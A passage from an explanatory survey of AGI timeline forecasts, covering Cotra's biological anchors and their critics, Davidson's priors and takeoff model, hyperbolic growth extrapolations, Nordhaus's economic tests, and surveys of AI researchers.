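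David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and objected most to this "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors (*Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*). The method matters because the anchors are so far apart. If they were measurements of one quantity, a statistician would give the most precise ones the most weight and get a fairly narrow answer. Cotra treated them as rival theories, so her combined estimate keeps the full spread. It covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

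### Turning FLOP into a year

Three trends connect the FLOP figures to dates. Epoch AI summarises Cotra's assumptions about them:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

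Her spreadsheet starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The table below simplifies the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor alone. It assumes that, from 2020, better algorithms halve the computation required every 2.5 years.

| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $32 billion | $440 billion (the 1% limit) |
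| FLOP which that buys | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.5 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP needed | 8 × 10³³ | 5 × 10³² | 3 × 10³¹ |

The run becomes affordable in about 2045, which is coincidentally also Kurzweil's year. Cotra's full calculation gives a later median, 2052, because it includes the anchors that require more computation and a 10% chance that none of the anchors is enough. In that case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. Her probabilities of transformative AI were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision.

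These are dates when somebody could afford the training run. Building and training the model might take longer, and Cotra did not try to model outside events that could halt AI research. She thought her figures were probably too high for the early years, because regulation and other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, and too low for later years, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build transformative AI by then.

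Cotra's model gives very different dates with other people's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran it with superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament and got a median of about 2090. Compared with Cotra, the superforecasters expected faster improvement in algorithms, but much slower growth in spending and slower falls in the price of computation, which together delayed the date by more than the better algorithms advanced it. Both sets of price forecasts were already wrong when the paper was published. It found that Cotra's was closer and that the actual price lay outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

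### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay calling biology-inspired timelines "the trick that never works". Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AGI could destroy humanity, argued that machines use computation differently from brains and evolution, so the amount that a brain or evolution used does not determine how much a machine will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with that much power.

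The computation a machine needs also depends on what its designers know, which can change suddenly. Cotra allowed for algorithms that improve at a steady rate. Reviewing the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), Alexander found Yudkowsky persuasive on the anchors and on his claim that unpredictable changes of approach are more realistic than steady progress. AI has been through such changes before, as when researchers moved on from writing logical rules by hand. Yudkowsky thought this made Cotra's dates too late, because if the current approach would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find a better one.

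A 2022 finding shows why it is difficult to base a model's size on the brain's. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to that number raised to the power 0.8. This helped people building the best model on a given budget to get more out of the same computation. But Cotra had fixed the number of parameters in advance. For a model scaled up from GPT-3's size to her 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the new exponent alone raises the data requirement more than fourfold, so she counted the result as a reason for a later date. A reader of her 2022 post asked how a more efficient way of training could delay AGI. It could if a machine really does need to be the size of the brain, an assumption Yudkowsky rejected.

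Defenders of the report mostly made more modest claims for it. Epoch AI noted that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable could serve as a "soft upper bound". On this reading, the calculation would still be useful if a new approach brought AI earlier than the model predicts, as Yudkowsky expected. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that some conclusions don't depend on most of the estimates. For example, he argued that AI models comparable in size to the human brain would probably appear within about a decade, and that at the report's rates of progress, even its most expensive anchors would probably become affordable this century.

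*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* restates Yudkowsky's complaint using the arithmetic of rough estimates. Suppose a calculation multiplies five guessed numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if the person guessing knows roughly how large each number should be. If one number has no real connection to the question, it does not help to be careful with the other four or to average that number with more guesses of the same kind. The essay's example is the evolution anchor, since the computing done by individual nematodes has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

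This is a strong argument against the evolution anchor but a weaker one against the forecast. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the median forecast, though Yudkowsky would reject that anchor too.

### The 2022 revision and Davidson's model

In 2022, two years after the report, Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040. She raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35% and put the chance by 2050 at 60%. She described these numbers as volatile.

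Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could then quickly develop better ones. In her example, if AI developers need ten more years to build an AI scientist, getting AI systems now that speed up their work tenfold would cut that to one year.

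The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. A model that writes code for AI experiments may not need to be able to master unfamiliar skills over months, which had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She therefore gave more weight to a brain-sized language model with a horizon of about one second, rather than the 32 seconds her short-horizon anchor had assumed. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. The Chinchilla result pointed the other way, as did the fact that companies had been slower than she expected to find valuable uses for language models.

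The 2020 report had treated progress in chips and algorithms as trends that would continue on their own, whatever anybody invested in research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced those trends in a 2023 model of AI "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. His model contains a feedback loop:

1. Money and labour go into research on chips and algorithms, which makes each dollar of training more effective.
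2. More effective training produces AI systems that can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including research tasks.
3. Those systems add to the research workforce, and progress in chips and algorithms speeds up.

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. According to Alexander, including the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI from the early 2050s to 2043.

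How much the loop speeds up AI research depends on how much that research needs besides labour. One reader of Cotra's update argued that computation already limits much of it, particularly the large experiments behind the best-performing models, and that automating the human work would not make the computers faster. If experiments take nine-tenths of a project's time and human work takes the other tenth, doing the human work instantly would shorten the project by only a tenth. The example of the AI scientist, by contrast, assumes that all the work speeds up tenfold.

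### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026, the early-2050s median looked too late to many people who follow AI forecasts. According to Alexander, most of the debate had moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and self-improvement could not explain the change because it had barely begun to have an effect. He drew his explanation from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Most of Crox's findings also apply to Cotra's report.

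Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, so the same amount of computation achieves three times as much as it did the year before. Cotra and Davidson expected all the inputs together to make training 3.6 times as effective each year. Raw computation alone grew that fast, and better algorithms brought the total to 10.7 times. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the projected date for AGI was 2030.

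The dates in the simplified table above shift in the same way. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year from 2020 and nothing else changes, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2033 instead of 2045. If the computation in the largest run also grows by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2025, the date is about 2030. The brain estimate, the horizon and the figure of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP are the same in all three cases.

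Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a model that nobody has built. Alexander suggests that she should have assumed faster progress instead. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

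Nobody has measured the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, which suggest that efficiency improves severalfold each year. The rate may also depend on the growth of computation. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that save more computation in larger training runs. If so, a forecaster can't treat better algorithms and bigger runs as separate trends. If spending on training reached a limit, as Cotra expected it eventually would, much of the algorithmic progress would slow too, and a forecast that assumed the threefold rate would continue would give too early a date.

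Cotra originally gave little probability to an error this large. She had put about 8% on transformative AI by 2030, the year that the corrected version of Davidson's model gives for AGI. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research whom Alexander quotes, had called Cotra's model overconfident because it treated the halving times as fixed numbers. Using a range of possible halving times would have raised the probability of early dates.

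The same evidence has not settled the argument with Yudkowsky. Alexander credits him with expecting AI sooner than 2050 but notes that the new approach he had predicted did not appear. Alexander thinks progress came mostly from larger training runs and more efficient algorithms, which Cotra had chosen to track. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a new approach did appear around 2024, when developers began to let models use much more computation while answering a question. It quotes estimates that GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT took about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter on that essay thinks the change matters less than it seems, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person to do the work. But to the extent that a model's ability depends on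 how much computation it uses while answering, a forecast based on training FLOP leaves out part of what determines when human-level AI will arrive.

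## Base rates and long-run growth curves

Training-compute models depend on guesses about brains, horizons and algorithms, and one bad guess can move the forecast date by decades. Some forecasters avoid these guesses by asking how likely AGI would seem to somebody who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and had not yet succeeded.

### Laplace's rule

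The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem when he asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and initially treated every value of that chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For AGI, let p be the chance of success in any one year.

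1. The chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The average of this over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1).
2. The chance of n failures in a row is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1).
3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m years will fail if the first n did: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).
4. The chance of success within those m years is the remainder, m/(n + m + 1).

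From 1956 to 2026, n is 70, which gives a 21% chance (19/90) of AGI by the end of 2045 and a 51% chance (74/145) by the end of 2100.

The assumption behind these figures seems unreasonable, even though the figures themselves look reasonable. In 1956, with no failures yet, the formula would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) points out that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%, and if it lasts two years, the chance falls to 83%.

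### A more modest starting point

Tom Davidson wrote that report for Open Philanthropy two years before his takeoff model. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He kept Laplace's method but replaced the even odds for the first year with a much lower probability. His central choice was 1 in 300.

The starting belief can be treated as a set of imaginary past attempts. Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real record begins. Davidson's version starts with one success and 299 failures, so the formula becomes m/(299 + n + m). This gives 19/388, or 5%, for 2045 and 74/443, or 17%, for 2100.

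The table applies the same formula to other first-year probabilities. Its second column shows how likely AGI by 2026 would have seemed in 1956.

| First-year probability | Chance by 2026, as seen in 1956 | Chance by 2045, given none by 2026 | Chance by 2100, given none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 99% | 21% | 51% |
| 1 in 50 | 59% | 14% | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 5% | 17% |
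| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 2% | 6% |

Every row uses the same record of seventy failures, so the differences come entirely from the starting beliefs. The failures lower an optimistic starting estimate the most. They cut Laplace's yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72, but Davidson's only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against it arriving soon. Anybody who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before the research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

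Counting years since 1956 in this way also can't support a claim that AGI will probably arrive by 2045, whatever first-year probability is assumed. Even if that probability were close to 100%, seventy years of failure would bring the chance of AGI by 2045 down to about 21%.

### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-year probability by comparing AGI with four reference classes, or sets of similar cases:

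- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so he adjusted for that and arrived at a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300. A more optimistic reading gave 1 in 50. He considered this class the most informative.
- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** Using high probabilities for all of them would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade. This suggested a limit of about 1 in 100.
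- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** He assumed that there had been two in all of history, and adjusted for the faster technological progress of modern times. This gave a limit of 1 in 130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. These were his best data, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

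Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought any first-year probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. He also tested how firmly to hold the starting belief, measured as a number of imaginary successes. If the first-year probability is 1 in 100 and fifty years of work then fail, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 150 with one imaginary success. With a tenth of a success it falls to 1 in 600, which he thought too large a change, and with ten successes it falls only to 1 in 105. He preferred to use between one half and one imaginary success.

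A reader of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected that a "first trial" at building AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. Asking what chance AI researchers had of finishing in 1957 is odd, but the same starting belief can be stated as a one-in-four chance within a century, which is easier to judge. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must solve several separate problems, so that success is very unlikely in the early years. When he kept the one-in-four chance within a century, the chance by 2036 rose from about 4% to between 5% and 7%, so the unrealistic first year makes little difference to the forecast.

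### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

Davidson also defined an attempt as a 1% increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI, because a year of work by a few dozen people is a smaller attempt than a year of work by tens of thousands. American research as a whole had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930, whereas the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. AI therefore had more attempts per year than a typical field, which raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

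His third measure counted each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as an attempt. Because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more, this measure gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. His cautious scenario assumed that the largest run of 2036 would cost $100 million and that a dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation as in 2020. Starting from GPT-3, that implies a run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, developers would have reached that size in 2026. If so, the field has made as many attempts in six years as the scenario assumed for sixteen. Because those attempts failed, the estimated chance per attempt is slightly lower, but if computation keeps growing this fast, there will be many more attempts before 2036 than the scenario assumed.

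In his final estimate, Davidson gave 30% of the starting weight to each of the three measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of the versions under which AGI by 2020 had been most likely. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the figure for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%, and for 2100 from 5% to 35%.

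Davidson meant these figures as starting points for people to adjust in the light of other evidence, because his method ignores what AI systems can and can't do. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. The method also ignores all the progress since then. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100, four times Davidson's figure. Someone who accepts his starting point would need strong evidence from AI itself to get that high.

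### Growth that reaches infinity

Other forecasters have looked for a pattern in the whole of human history. For thousands of years, population and economic output grew faster as they got larger. Mathematicians can describe this kind of growth with the equation

dN/dt = a × N^(1+k),

where N is the size of the population or economy and a and k are constants. Dividing both sides by N shows that the growth rate is a × Nᵏ. If k is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If k is above zero, the growth rate rises with N, and the solution is a hyperbolic curve:

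N = 1 / [k × a × (T − t)]^(1/k).

As time t approaches the date T, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero and N becomes infinite. The time remaining until T is always 1 divided by the product of k and the current growth rate. When k is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the next 25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. An exponential curve, by contrast, never reaches infinity.

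In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the most famous example, in the journal *Science*. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that their best value of k was about 1. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe this prediction. He was using the equation to draw attention to population growth.

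The date passed in November 2026 with a little over 8 billion people alive. The curve had predicted more than 200 billion for the start of that year. At first, though, it had been too low, predicting about 3.5 billion for 1974, when the real figure was 4 billion. The population stayed ahead of the curve until the early 1990s, so a forecaster who checked every year would have seen no shortfall for three decades. By 1999 the curve was at about 6.7 billion, but the world had only 6 billion people.

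### World output and the year 2047

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, who also reviewed Cotra's biological anchors, fitted a curve of this kind to the value of everything the world produces. His data start in 10,000 BCE, when he estimated that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, which makes world output $1.6 billion a year. By 2019, the figure was $73.6 trillion.

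Roodman added randomness to the equation to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Output exploded by 3000 BCE in one of them and still hadn't exploded by 5000 CE in others. When he started the simulations from the actual output of 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range shows how precisely the data fix the median, assuming the equation is right. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same median.

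Roodman explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. In the next round, output would rise 49-fold. Real inventions take time to spread, so output would never become infinite, but Roodman thinks it could become enormous and that AI is the most plausible cause.

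The smooth curve fits history less well than the overall match suggests. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than the model would have predicted from earlier data, and since 1990 it has been lower. Hanson (2000) modelled the same history as a series of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last. On that view, the industrial revolution was a jump to a new mode, so there is no single curve to extrapolate to a date.

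Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests and rejects the idea that the growth rate has risen in direct proportion to the size of the economy, which would make k equal to 1. Roodman replied that any k above zero still leads to infinity, and that he had estimated k at about 0.55. He is right about the mathematics, but growth can be hyperbolic over twelve thousand years as a whole without being hyperbolic now.

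### The broken feedback

Recent growth suggests that the world economy isn't following this curve. If k is 0.55 and output reaches infinity in 2047, the formula for the time remaining implies that world output would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had doubled since 2000, which is an average of less than 4% a year.

*1960* (2019), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the singularity was "cancelled" around the time von Foerster published. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children than they could support. The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved. Open Philanthropy dates the start of the break in this pattern to the late nineteenth century. Its report on explosive growth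 explains that steady growth followed because output could still increase capital and technology, but without a matching increase in labour, those two were not enough to keep growth accelerating.

Machines that can have ideas might restore the link between greater output and more new ideas. An economy can turn its profits into more human researchers only very slowly, but it could spend them on more computers running AI researchers. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* finds that the most plausible growth theories are consistent with this argument. In these theories, ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow just to keep economic growth steady, as it has been since about 1880. If more output also produces more people to look for ideas, the theories allow growth to accelerate without limit.

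In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, meaning growth at roughly ten times the usual rate in today's richest economies. They warn against much confidence in the estimate, partly because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested.

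If this reply is correct, the case for AGI in 2047 is weaker. Growth would return to the hyperbolic path only after machines could do the work of researchers, and the historical data don't show when that will be. The data do support the idea that AGI could speed up growth dramatically.

### Nordhaus's tests

If computers were already starting to restore the feedback, economic statistics might show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in American data. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

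In Nordhaus's model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily firms can replace labour with "information capital", such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, the economy still needs people for work that computers can't do, and cheaper computing eventually stops mattering. If it is above one, information capital takes over more and more of production. Since the economy also produces information capital, growth then accelerates without limit. In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, kept the labour force constant and let the technology improve by 10% a year. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then rose sharply after about 70 years.

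| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, too uncertain to tell which side | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, then about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
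| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Up overall, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Faster productivity growth outside the computer industries, which official figures might have missed | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when about 80% of income goes to capital. At the recent pace, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

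His tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to transform American growth by about 2015, when most of his data end, but they are weaker evidence about 2045. He projected the trends in straight lines, although in his own model capital accumulates faster and faster as the singularity approaches. The model also assumes that computers improve smoothly and that the elasticity stays fixed. A machine that could do nearly all cognitive work would raise the elasticity, perhaps within a few years, and earlier data might show little sign of the change.

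## Surveys of AI researchers

People who build AI systems should notice a change in AI before it shows up in economic statistics, which may take years. Researchers have surveyed them since the 1970s about when machines will match human beings. Most of the mid-century dates that newspapers attribute to "experts" come from these surveys.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews the older polls, including one of the earliest, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Most respondents expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more, so only its arrival before 2023 could have proved them wrong.

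### Müller and Bostrom's poll

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as a machine able to practise most professions at least as well as a typical person. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

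This definition is easier to satisfy than the one AI Impacts later used under the same name. The machine has to match only a typical worker in most professions, regardless of what the machine costs. A system that did all desk work but could not change a boiler valve would meet the definition if more than half of all professions were desk jobs.

The groups surveyed were the hundred most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek AI association, and people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on AGI. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates. The computer scientist Toby Walsh criticised this mixture in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Of the 170 people who replied, 72 came from an AGI conference, whose attendees were the keenest to take part, and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors. Most AI researchers at the time were building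 programs for narrow tasks, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so a sample in which AGI researchers make up over 40% probably gives an earlier date than the whole field would.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has surveyed a broader group four times. She and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, the team made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI more demanding by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

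| When the researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The results of the last survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which also reports the survey's dates, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and then removed the people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. Portfolio gives 2059 as the HLMI year for the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The difference is probably rounding, because the respondents' combined forecast was 37 years from the summer of 2022.

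The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the next 14 months. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave much the same answers as everyone else, so the larger pool of conferences does not explain the big shift in 2023. Individual forecasts remained very far apart, and the average became more precise only because more people answered.

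A separate survey in 2019 suggests that the later rush towards earlier dates had not yet begun. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports that researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their 50% date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. That group was small, and the change was not statistically significant.

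The researchers' forecasts for HLMI differ from forecasts of a singularity. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within a given time after HLMI. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. They also asked about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Someone who held all these median views would expect HLMI in the 2040s and think vastly superhuman machines more likely than not by the late 2070s.

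### From three answers to one curve

The AI Impacts team fitted a curve to each researcher's three answers, then averaged the curves to get the published dates. The curves are gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the timescale. Each curve starts at zero today and rises towards 100%.

Three invented researchers show what the averaging does. Ana gives a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben's answers are 6, 20 and 47 years, and Carla's are 32, 101 and 233. Gamma curves of the form

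chance within t years = 1 − (1 + t/θ) × e^(−t/θ)

fit all three if the timescale θ is 6 years for Ana, 12 for Ben and 60 for Carla.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 7% | under 1% | 9% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% | 1% | 24% |
| 23 | 90% | 57% | 6% | 51% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 20% | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

Ana's forecast accounts for most of the average in the early years, and Carla's accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt after fifty years. The group's average therefore reaches 10% after about five years and 50% after about 22, but takes almost 150 years to reach 90%. None of the three individual forecasts is that wide. The researchers' average in the real 2023 survey is lopsided in the same way. It reaches 10% in 2027, four years after they answered, and 50% twenty years after that.

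The year in which the average reaches 50% depends little on how late the latest answers are. If Carla thought AGI would never arrive, the average would reach 50% only about a year and a half later. It could never rise above 67%, however, and the method can't represent that limit because every gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. This matters little for a claim about 2045 but more for "AGI before 2100", because even a researcher who thinks there is a fair chance that HLMI is impossible is assigned a curve that treats its eventual arrival as certain.

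### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked their timing questions in two ways. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Anybody with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. In 2023, the group that supplied years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the group that supplied probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' forecasts.

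The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced later dates when respondents were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years. Nobody has established why. Perhaps seeing 10, 20 and 50 years listed makes fifty years seem like an ordinary wait, or perhaps many respondents are reluctant to assign a probability above 50% to something so strange happening within twenty years.

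The difference in wording changed the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. But wording can't explain that shift, because both surveys used both wordings. Among respondents who gave years, the change between surveys was statistically significant. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier forecasts than of any particular year.

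The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. Respondents expected FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The two dates should almost coincide, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have had similar opinions.

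The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before forecasting full automation, researchers forecast when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last automated and gave a date for it. A researcher who had just named midwives, for example, would probably date full automation no earlier than the automation of midwives. Researchers who answered the HLMI question were not first asked to think of such a job.

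If this explanation is right, the HLMI dates are too early for the event that the question describes. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "every task" is a far higher bar than "most tasks". Researchers who read the question quickly may have answered it for something closer to AGI in the everyday sense. The 2047 date would then be a fair summary of their views on AGI, and 2116 a better summary of their views on machines that can do everything. But this is a guess, and the data are equally consistent with researchers having no firm opinion about either.

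The 2023 survey contains two more checks on consistency. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they began working in it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median wait calculated this way was 19 years, close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% in the first half. It also describes a typical area, whereas HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, so the agreement with 24 years may be partly coincidence.

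The forecasts for individual tasks are harder to reconcile with the HLMI date. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both included 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Between the two surveys, the expected dates for these moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen. Of the 18 milestones that the team had also asked about in 2016, 15 had moved later since then, although HLMI had moved earlier.

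### Who answers

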